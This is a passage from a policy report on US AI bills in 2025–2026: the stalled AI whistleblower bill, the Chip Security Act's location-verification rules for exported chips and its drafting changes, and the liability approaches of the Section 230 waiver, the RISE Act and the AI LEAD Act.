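Neither the Senate HELP Committee nor the House Education and Workforce Committee had marked up its chamber's bill by December 6, 2026. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows no committee activity on the Senate bill after its referral. BillTrack50 lists the referral as the House bill's last action, though it had eight sponsors, two Republicans and six Democrats.

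General hostility to whistleblowers is a poor explanation. Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows that the Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, which strengthens an existing law for defense contractors, in the same month as the chip bill.

Committee assignments probably mattered more. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee and could have scheduled a markup there, but S. 1792 is an employment bill, so it went to HELP, where he has no seat. According to Legisletter, only one of HELP's 23 members had cosponsored the bill in June 2026, and it had gained no new cosponsor for more than eight months. Its support from both parties was less useful because so little of it came from the committee that had to act. The House bill had a similar problem, since Obernolte does most of his work on AI through the Science Committee.

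The bill's breadth may also have hurt it. The chip and contractor bills are narrow, while S. 1792 would let employees at almost any company that uses AI seek double back pay and, in some cases, a jury trial. Some members who dislike employment lawsuits may have objected privately. Legisletter lists eight lobbying filings on the bill by BSA, a trade group for business software companies, but the filings don't show that BSA opposed it.

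By 2026, the sponsors were also putting whistleblower protections into larger bills. Lieu included them in a wide-ranging AI bill. *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by his office, quotes him as saying the bill was "not designed to be controversial". Obernolte's Great American AI Act combines its own whistleblower protections with the override of state AI laws described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Popular provisions help a disputed package win support, so its sponsors had less reason to pass them separately.

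Some whistleblower advocates had already rejected that bargain. In a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they strongly supported S. 1792 but opposed trading it for preemption. They argued that if Congress displaced state AI laws, some of the conduct employees reported would no longer be illegal, and the authorities would have less power to act on their reports.

On June 24, 2026, Grassley and Coons tried to bypass HELP by filing an amendment, SA 6115, to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical to those in S. 1792. The amendment was "ordered to lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 2026), meaning senators could call it up later but had not yet considered it. That day's list included more than 200 other amendments to the bill.

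## Location verification for exported AI chips

Rewards for informants only help if somebody notices that chips have gone missing. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use location verification, a technical or physical check that an exported AI chip is at the location listed on its export license. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate bill, S. 1705, on May 8, 2025, according to LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB1705* (2025). A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House companion, H.R. 3447, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and six other members.

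The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Exporters need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and they state in the application where the chips will go and who will use them. But a buyer in Malaysia can resell the chips after they arrive, and BIS may never find out.

An estimated 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, reached China illegally in 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund also cites more than $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in three months of 2025. For comparison, it says Huawei, the Chinese technology company, can make only 200,000 AI chips a year. These figures are rough because smuggled sales go unreported, and the fund was using them to argue for a bill.

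Prosecutors have since alleged smuggling on a similar scale. In March 2026, they indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, for allegedly diverting chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Justice Department charged three people over "billions of dollars" of chips, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office. A headline linked in Wccftech's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce Chip Security Act* puts the amount at $2.5 billion and mentions fake servers. If that figure is right, the alleged scheme was worth between a third and a half of the fund's estimate for all of 2024.

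Nvidia designs most of the chips in question. When the bill appeared in May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, called the smuggling "just a fact" and worried that his bureau had caught only a small part of it.

### Safety groups and China hawks

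The bill's backers in the House mostly talk about war and competition with China. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's release *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill was about "winning the AI Arms Race." FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from a hawkish foreign policy group, argues that smuggled chips power Chinese companies' AI models.

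The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes nearly the same case for the bill as the China hawks. Its arguments include hypersonic missile simulations, the surveillance of Uyghurs and America's lead in computing power, but not the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

Safety groups have another reason to care where chips are. Ideas for training better models spread easily, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips, which are physical and can be counted. Export controls can also limit what developers abroad can train, which American licensing can't. Some people also hope for a treaty to slow or stop AI development, which would be hard to enforce without knowing where the chips are. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a supporter of such a treaty, calls for Commerce to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, partly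 for this purpose.

The two camps would disagree about a data center in a friendly country that buys 50,000 chips legally, keeps them on site and trains a dangerous model on them. This would not violate the Chip Security Act, which might satisfy a China hawk but not somebody who fears the model itself. The fund also argues that verification would let American companies export more chips, which is unlikely to appeal to anyone who wants AI development to slow down.

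### Timing a chip's reply

The most discussed method is ping-based location verification. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The signature shows which chip replied, and the response time limits how far away the chip can be.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so only half the round trip counts:

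maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × (round-trip time ÷ 2)

Suppose a chip answers a server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so in a 2-millisecond round trip the chip can be at most 300 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, in southern China, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least about 17 milliseconds.

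In practice, the reply from Shenzhen would take longer, because light in an optical fiber travels at roughly 200 km per millisecond, which raises the minimum to 26 milliseconds, and cables rarely run in a straight line.

Without the random number, a smuggler could have the chip sign replies in advance and leave them on a computer in Singapore. Forwarding the server's messages from Singapore to Shenzhen wouldn't work, because the extra distance would delay the reply.

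A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. Congestion can delay a signal, so a chip that takes 20 milliseconds to answer could be in Shenzhen or in the same building as the server. The reply shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km. The obvious remedy is for the server to query the chip many times and keep the fastest reply, since random delays can only make a chip look farther away.

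Tim Fist, a former engineer, said the method would locate chips to the country level, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. That should be enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but other places are much closer to China. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the nearest part of China, so a server there would need a reply from the chip within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule China out. If the chip takes a millisecond to produce its signature, it will fail this test even if it is next to the server.

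### Ways around the check

A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could defeat the check by having an ordinary computer in Singapore sign replies while the chip worked in Shenzhen. How often this would happen depends on how well the chip's existing security protects the key.

Switching the chip off is much easier, since a chip without power or an internet connection doesn't respond. An unresponsive chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage, or in a data center deliberately cut off from the internet. A useful law therefore has to specify what an exporter must do when a chip stops responding.

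Location checks could also miss chips that nobody declares for export. A smuggler could buy servers in Texas and ship them to China with a false label. The Chip Security Act applies to exported chips, so the seller might never have set up a check for these servers, and nobody would be expecting them to report their location. Manufacturers could build location verification into every chip they sell, but the bill wouldn't clearly require them to check the location of chips inside the United States.

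Timing also doesn't prove who is using a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that a chip in a Singapore server could belong to Google's or Microsoft's cloud business, or to a Chinese shell company training a model. A Chinese developer could also rent the chip over the internet without moving it. The Commerce Department now has separate rules on remote access, and it would need them even if location verification worked perfectly.

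### From 180 days to a year

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) became longer and weaker in the year after its introduction. The original version gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require that advanced chips be "outfitted with" location verification mechanisms before export. It also required license holders to report credible information that a chip had moved, gone to another user, or been tampered with.

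The Secretary would have a year from enactment to study stronger mechanisms. The study would have to cover ways to check what computations a chip is performing and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, such as a kill switch that disables them remotely. Within two years of finishing it, the Secretary would have to require any mechanisms judged appropriate.

Foster originally planned a similar measure, which would have stopped unlicensed chips from booting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*.

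By July 15, 2025, the first deadline had doubled to a year. The new text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by", which allowed methods outside the chip itself, such as data center inspections. The draft accepted periodic audits at the customer's site, certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips, pings, or another method the Secretary approved.

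The July draft also limited the bill to chips marketed for AI data centers. It added that nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require a kill switch or a hardware-based location check. That is weaker than a ban, because the Secretary may still be free to require a kill switch under some other power.

The next draft, from August 29, was an amendment for the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) kept the one-year deadline and the same options but dropped the request for a study of kill switches. The draft was unfinished. It gave the Secretary two years to complete the study of stronger mechanisms but only one year to report the results to Congress, and a drafter had left a question in the text about what record the government was supposed to maintain.

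The substitute that the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up in March 2026 kept the year and the choice of methods. Rehman quotes its main requirement, that a mechanism allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". The main focus thus moved from where a chip is, in the May 2025 text, to whether it has gone somewhere forbidden.

The difference matters when chips pass through a third country. Huizenga's office mentions an earlier case in which smugglers allegedly used Thailand and Malaysia. Under the May 2025 text, a license holder who learned that chips meant for Singapore were in Malaysia would have to tell BIS, which might intercept them before they reached China. Under the March 2026 reporting rule, the holder could say that the check had worked because it showed the chips were not in China. Other export rules might still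 require a report, but BIS would get less warning under the bill itself.

However, the March substitute better handles chips that stop responding. The original reporting duty depended on credible information, which such a chip may not provide. The substitute calls for a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs, so a smuggler could no longer avoid a report just by unplugging the chip.

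In June, Huizenga proposed another version as an amendment to the defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Commerce would have up to 210 days to choose which mechanisms to recommend, and the requirement to secure chips would apply only "to the extent consistent with" those recommendations, so a Secretary who recommended very little could enforce very little. The amendment also made the rule on failed checks optional, saying only that the regulations "may" include it, which would bring back the problem of silent chips.

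| Version | First deadline | Accepted methods | Stronger mechanisms later |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | 180 days | Location verification that chips are "outfitted with" | Secretary must require those judged appropriate |
| July and August 2025 drafts | One year | Audits, company certifications, pings or another approved method | Secretary must require them |
| March 2026 substitute | One year | Audits, company attestations, pings or another approved method | Secretary may require them |
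| June 2026 amendment | One year, within the limits of Commerce's recommendations | Same as March 2026 | Secretary may require them |

The June amendment has some sensible additions. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions, so it could be stricter where smuggling is common. It could also waive the rules, but only if its other powers had proved insufficient and the rules were both an undue burden on American competitiveness and inconsistent with national security. Congress would get 30 days' notice, up from seven in the 2025 drafts.

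### The committee vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the substitute on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro charges. Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote, but Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026) records the action as "by the Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", and Huizenga's office gives the same count. Committees sometimes take a voice vote and then a recorded one, which may explain the discrepancy.

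The bill's subject probably helped, because a member who would never vote to regulate American AI developers can still vote for a bill aimed at Chinese smugglers. The concessions probably helped too. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback.

The government's costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million through 2031. That is about 0.25% of the lower estimate of the value of chips smuggled in 2024.

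Companies' costs are much less clear. The office estimated that the bill's mandates would cost private firms less than $214 million a year, but that figure leaves out the cost of putting the security mechanisms in place. This is because exporters have no right to a license, so the office doesn't count new conditions for getting one as a mandate. As a result, neither side can use the estimate to show what tracking would cost the industry.

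The Congressional Budget Office also expects the bill to lead BIS to deny more license applications. This is hard to reconcile with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's claim that verification would allow more exports. The claim could still be right in the long run if BIS relaxed its rules once it trusted the checks, but the March text doesn't require BIS to do so.

### Can companies do it?

Supporters say most of the technology exists. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products, and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own AI chips.

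Alphabet's example is encouraging, but it is an easier case because the company is tracking its own chips in its own data centers, where the staff want the system to work. An export check has to work even when the person holding the chip may be trying to evade it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In a separate letter, trade associations asked that companies validate the technology at global scale before any mandate took effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since companies can't test a system worldwide without deploying it. It adds that working prototypes run on Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Nvidia has called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop".

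It is reasonable to call pings untested as a defense against determined smugglers, but harder to call location verification infeasible, particularly under the March 2026 text, which accepts on-site audits. Audits may be expensive or easy to fool, but companies know how to send someone to count servers.

In November 2026, Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster is one of the bill's leading supporters, so his account is weaker evidence than a document would be. His account is plausible, though, because Nvidia had already built part of such a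 system.

Nvidia announced that system, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centers, and Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. At the time, the company wouldn't elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia presented the location verification tool as an anti-smuggling measure and said it would require non-U.S. "neocloud" providers, which specialize in renting out AI computing power, to use it. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also said it would continue visiting customers' sites to check on chips after shipment.

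This is real progress, and it makes the claim that tracking is infeasible look rather weak. But it is a company policy that Nvidia could drop, and the new requirement covers only neoclouds. A smuggler that isn't a neocloud could still sell servers to a Chinese buyer through a front company. Nvidia also has good commercial reasons to prefer its own program to a federal one, especially while Congress is considering including the bill in the annual defense act.

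Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology backed the Chip Security Act in a letter that NBC News reported in June 2026, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. The companies argued that the bill would close loopholes and make American chip companies more competitive. They know the subject well but might also gain customers if exporters had to track their chips.

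### Could tracking make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is more concerned about hackers than smugglers. Manufacturers would probably sell the same chips at home and abroad, so a flaw in the tracking system could expose the location of chips used by the military or in power plants. An attacker who gained control of a kill switch could even shut those systems down.

The group compares the bill to the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while giving the government a way to listen in. A researcher found a major flaw in the chip the following year, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

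The comparison to the Clipper chip is a good argument against kill switches, and later drafts of the bill dropped a proposed study of them. The comparison is less convincing against pings. The Clipper chip gave outsiders access to people's conversations, while a ping needs only a signed reply, which doesn't reveal what the chip is computing or let anyone turn it off. Any extra software can still have bugs, and security mechanisms tend to sit in the most sensitive parts of a system. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that chips already send out a lot of temperature and power data, so a signed reply would add fairly little.

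The group also says that tracking would consume power and slow chips down. That could be true of a mechanism that constantly inspects a chip's work, but it is hard to believe of one that signs a short message a few times a day.

Its concern about foreign customers is more serious. A government or bank in another country may not want an American server checking on its chips, even if the software is harmless, and Chinese suppliers would readily point this out. On-site audits avoid putting new software on the chip, but some customers will object even more to American inspectors.

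### Is the revised bill too weak?

Some supporters of chip tracking think Congress has conceded too much. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the March 2026 text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. A company that knows when an inspector is coming can move incriminating equipment or bring in equipment that is supposed to be there.

The Super Micro case strengthens this objection. If the alleged scheme did use fake servers, an inspector who only counts boxes could count the fakes. A better audit would make each chip sign a random number while the inspector watches, or compare serial numbers with the exporter's records. Commerce could require either check in its regulations, but the bill doesn't tell it to.

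Attestations look even weaker, because a dishonest company can sign a false one. The drafters seem to have anticipated this, since the option requires an American company or its subsidiary to keep continuous, secure control of the chips. Microsoft could attest to chips in a data center it runs in Malaysia, but a manufacturer could not attest to chips in servers it had sold. The June amendment loosens this requirement by also accepting attestations from other entities the Secretary considers reliable.

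Rehman's other main complaint is the bill's timeline. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first checks might not be mandatory until December 2027. The study of stronger mechanisms could take until December 2028, and any requirement to use them might not come until December 2030, a year later than under the original text. The Secretary could also decide not to require them at all.

If smuggling continued at the estimated rate for 2024, about 71,000 more chips would reach China during the extra six months before the first checks, though even good checks would stop only some of them. Chips that had already left the country would mostly stay outside the system, because the requirement applies when somebody exports or transfers a chip after the rules take effect.

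A longer deadline has some value for pings, because a rushed system with weak keys would be easy to fool and hard to replace once it was on hundreds of thousands of chips. Audits don't need a year of engineering, so Commerce could require them quickly and add pings when they are ready. The March text would allow this, since all the deadlines are maximums.

Tom Cotton and his fellow sponsors wrote in a March 2026 letter that "no tool is foolproof". They are right, but location checks could still be useful. A smuggler who has to steal keys, build fake servers or bribe an auditor faces higher costs and more chances of getting caught. How much the costs rise depends on choices that the revised text leaves to the Commerce Department.

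Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Under that bill, an advanced chip would need a license to operate and would have to prove it had one before it could connect. This is close to the plan he described to Reuters in May 2025, which the first version of the Chip Security Act then left out.

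## Liability as an alternative to licensing: the RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act

Licensing, testing and chip tracking are meant to work before an AI system hurts anybody. Liability applies afterwards, when an injured person sues and a court decides whether the company has to pay. The government doesn't tell the company which precautions to take, so the company chooses its own and bears the cost if they prove inadequate.

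The company's liability depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless. Courts sometimes test this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a $2 million filter would remove a 10% chance of a $50 million injury. The expected harm is $5 million, so a company that leaves the filter out is negligent. If the filter cost $8 million, leaving it out would be reasonable, and the victim would get nothing.

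Under strict liability, the company pays the $50 million whether or not it was careless. It would still skip the $8 million filter, because that costs more than the $5 million it expects to pay. But it has to count injuries as a cost of the product, and may decide that a very risky product isn't worth selling. Courts also don't have to decide what counts as careful AI development, which is a big advantage when experts disagree about it.

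Ordinary product law mixes the two rules. A seller can be strictly liable, but only if the product had a defect, meaning a flaw in its manufacture, design or warnings that made it unreasonably dangerous. Congress can also create a safe harbor, which protects companies from liability if they meet stated conditions.

### The Section 230 bill

Hawley and Blumenthal started with S. 1993, introduced on June 14, 2023, which would stop AI companies from using Section 230 as a defense. Section 230, passed in 1996, limits lawsuits over users' posts. It may not protect a chatbot's answers anyway, because the company's own system composes them, but it was written long before today's generative chatbots, and a company could argue that it applies.

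The U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023), about a page long, would remove that immunity from any claim involving "the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by an online service. Websites would keep their separate protection for removing objectionable material in good faith. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, the sponsors gave the example of deepfakes of ordinary people. A victim would still need some other legal ground, such as defamation, because the bill created no new right to sue.

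The word "use" made the bill very broad. Suppose a customer posts a false review of a restaurant, and the website translates it with generative AI. The restaurant could argue that its claim involves the use of AI, so the website should be liable for the customer's lie. Limiting the bill to false statements that the AI itself added would have avoided this.

Free speech groups and technology companies opposed the bill together. In a letter of December 11, 2023, a coalition including the R Street Institute warned of threats to free expression, content moderation and innovation (R Street Institute, 2023). Other signers included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Americans for Prosperity, according to TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User-Generated Content at Risk*, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group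 (CCIA, 2023).

On December 13, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. He argued that parents should be able to take AI companies to court on the "same terms as anybody else", according to *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Ted Cruz objected, which blocked the request. Cruz was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, which had received the bill in June. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended.

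### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, took nearly the opposite approach in her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, S. 2081, introduced on June 12, 2025. The bill would give AI developers immunity if they published information about their products.

The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. The professional must hold a license or other official authorization, owe clients a duty of care, and exercise independent judgment. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) lists physicians, attorneys, engineers and financial advisors as examples, though many American engineers work without a license and would not count.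 Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home could still sue the developer.

The immunity would be open to developers of any size, including companies that sell someone else's model under their own brand. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both current. The model card describes the product's training data sources, test methods, performance, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures and appropriate uses.

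The specification, the more unusual requirement, includes the system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's question), any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. Outsiders could compare these with what the model does. A developer could redact trade secrets unrelated to safety, but would have to justify each redaction in writing.

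VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* calls this a "transparency mandate", which is too strong, because a developer that prefers secrecy could go without the immunity. Companies would be most tempted to do so if their specifications are embarrassing or if they sell few products to professionals anyway.

A developer would lose the immunity if it engaged in reckless or willful misconduct. The bill would override state claims that the immunity covers, except those for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

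Companies must also update the documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure. Suppose a company learns on March 1 that its product confuses two drugs. If the product injures a patient on March 20, the company probably keeps its immunity even if it has told nobody, unless a court considers the silence reckless. If the injury happens on April 10 and the company still hasn't updated its documents, it loses its immunity only if the omission caused the injury. The company might keep its immunity by showing that the doctor never read the documents.

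The definition of "error" also has an odd gap. It covers false outputs that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, and failures at tasks the product is claimed to perform. The immunity might therefore not cover a harmful output that nobody could foresee, on a task the product was never claimed to perform, even though the developer is least to blame for it.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) on September 29, 2025, the same day as Hawley's testing bill. The bill would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause.

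It offers four grounds for suing a developer:

- The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when used or misused in a foreseeable way.

The fourth ground is strict liability. The developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care", unless a later substantial modification alone caused the harm.

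The bill is unclear about how the first and fourth grounds relate to each other. A person who blames a defective design normally has to prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". But the bill attaches that requirement to the first ground. An injured person would naturally sue under the fourth and argue that they did not have to prove an alternative, while the developer would reply that this reading makes the requirement pointless.

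"Design" includes the choice of training data, fine-tuning, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. This definition is useful for frontier models because their developers often don't know in advance what the models will be able to do. If a developer broke an applicable safety law, its product would automatically be considered defective with respect to the risks that law addressed. Obeying the law would count in the developer's favor but would not guarantee that it won the case.

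Like the whistleblower bill, the AI LEAD Act has no compute threshold. Its definition of AI covers software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to make or assist predictions or decisions, so a navigation app would probably qualify. The harms the act covers include physical, financial and reputational injury, and emotional distress.

The U.S. Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue. The list leaves out companies, even though the bill's headings refer to liability for harm to a "business or consumer" and its definition of a claimant includes corporations. The drafters probably didn't intend this omission, but it might leave a bank hacked by an AI agent with no clear right to sue on its own behalf.

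A person would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For children, the four years would start at age 18. The act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier, which the National Law Review says could raise due process concerns.

Businesses that use an AI system, called "deployers", would be liable as developers if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would dismiss the deployer from the case as long as the developer was in it and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could owe everything the developer would have owed.

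Neither developers nor deployers could use their terms and conditions to waive users' rights, rule out a court or unreasonably limit liability. Developers couldn't put such terms in contracts with deployers either. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.

The act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep or pass stronger protections. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, an analysis by the law firm Leake & Andersson, describes the act as a safety net of minimal protection.

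### A doctor relies on a wrong dose

A doctor asks an AI model for the dose of a drug, gets a figure ten times too high, and prescribes it without checking. The overdose injures the patient's kidneys, causing $3 million in harm. The doctor has $1 million of malpractice insurance and few other assets.

Under present law, the patient would sue the doctor for malpractice and could probably win. A claim against the developer is much less certain. State courts differ over whether software is a product, and the developer would blame the doctor's failure to check. PYMNTS calls liability for professional uses of AI "a murky area", with rules that vary by state. But UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that courts have begun to treat AI systems as products. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, for instance, the court let a product liability claim against a chatbot developer proceed, without deciding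 whether the chatbot was defective.

Under the RISE Act, a developer that had published everything would be immune, and the patient could be left up to $2 million short. The developer could lose the immunity if it knew about frequent dosing errors and recklessly ignored them. The patient's lawyer might also argue that the immunity never applied, because a doctor who copies a number without thinking isn't exercising "independent professional judgment". If a court agreed, the developer would have the least protection when the professional was careless, which is when accidents are most likely. But the phrase more naturally describes what the profession requires, which doesn't change because of one lapse.

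The RISE Act's allocation of liability is fairly sensible when the error is a dose the doctor could have looked up in a minute. It makes less sense as professionals rely on AI for work they can't readily check. A doctor who can't see the training data is poorly placed to insure against its flaws.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the patient could sue the developer in federal court in addition to bringing the malpractice claim. The patient might point to an alternative design that checks every dose against a drug database. The developer couldn't avoid liability just because the doctor was careless, since trusting a confident answer is a foreseeable misuse. A warning to verify all doses might defeat a failure-to-warn claim, but it would not necessarily excuse a bad design.

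One mistake still wouldn't prove a defect. If the model recommended a dangerous dose once in 100,000 answers, and doctors working without it made such mistakes once in 10,000, the developer could reasonably argue that its product made patients safer. The patient would have a better case if the model had repeatedly recommended dangerous doses of the same drug.

The developer's finances also matter to the doctor, because the AI LEAD Act could make the doctor liable for the developer's share of the damages if the developer was a startup that had since gone bankrupt. The doctor could seek repayment from the startup but would usually recover little or nothing.

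### A catastrophe costing more than the company is worth

Suppose a terrorist uses a model's instructions to make a pathogen that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million a death, the damages would come to $1 trillion. If the developer were worth $100 billion, each family would get about $1 million, even if every family won and the company sold everything.

Under current law, the families would have to show that the developer was careless or that its model was defective, and the developer would argue that the terrorist's crime was the true cause. The RISE Act would not change this, because the terrorist isn't a professional serving a client.

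The RISE Act's immunity could matter a great deal in other catastrophes, though. Suppose a licensed engineer used a model to check a dam, the model missed a fatal weakness, and the collapse destroyed a city. The developer would be immune unless it had been reckless, because the Act has no exception for very large losses. The engineer would face damages that no engineer could pay.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the families in the pathogen case would have a stronger claim. Developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons, so they would struggle to argue that this misuse was unforeseeable. The families would still have to prove causation, and the developer's bankruptcy would leave most of the damages unpaid.

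The rule on deployers might let plaintiffs recover more money. A cloud company that runs the model for paying customers "operates" it for third parties, so it could be liable in place of the bankrupt developer, and the largest cloud companies are worth trillions of dollars. Cloud companies would therefore have a strong reason to refuse models from reckless or poorly financed developers. This might make the rule the most powerful part of the bill, whether or not the sponsors intended that effect.

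### Will developers pay for the risks they create?

The economic argument for liability is that it makes developers pay for the risks they create, which gives them a reason to reduce those risks. Officials don't have to predict the dangers or approve each release. A developer usually knows its own model better than a regulator does, and a careful developer doesn't have to wait for permission.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, and that regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might never be sued. All of these conditions hold for frontier AI, which weakens the case for relying on either approach alone.

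Insolvency is the biggest weakness in the argument. If the company in the last example runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. A $300 million safeguard that eliminated the risk would be well worth its price to society but not to shareholders. Supporters of licensing rely on the same gap between the expected harm and the company's expected loss.

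Problems of proof reduce the incentive further. If victims had only an even chance of winning, the expected loss would fall to $50 million. The terrorist might have consulted three models and a textbook, and each developer would argue that the other sources were enough. When someone runs an open-weight model privately, the developer has no record of the conversation.

AI agents also raise the question of who is liable, since the developer and the user both influence what an agent does. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on AI liability, cites an estimate that the length of tasks agents could complete was doubling every seven months. The longer an agent works without supervision, the harder it is to trace a harm to one instruction from the user.

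Some harms leave no one to sue or be sued. If an AI system killed everybody, there would be no plaintiffs or courts. A company's executives might still fear dying in such a disaster, but the threat of damages would give them no further reason to be careful. A harm might also take 20 years to appear, by which time the company could be gone.

### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

The usual remedy for defendants who can't pay damages is compulsory insurance, as with cars. An insurer would charge dangerous developers more and could demand inspections or refuse to cover a model. A developer that couldn't find cover couldn't operate, so insurers would in effect be issuing licenses. Unlike officials, insurers would have money at stake, but they have very little data on AI catastrophes for setting prices.

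Insurance couldn't cover the worst cases either. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) warns of harm on a scale that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". A $10 billion policy would pay 1% of the damages in the pathogen case. U.S. law partly addresses this problem for nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, but it also caps their total liability. Neither the RISE Act nor the AI LEAD Act would require insurance.

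Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger risk the developer had taken, and the developer would pay them while it still had money.

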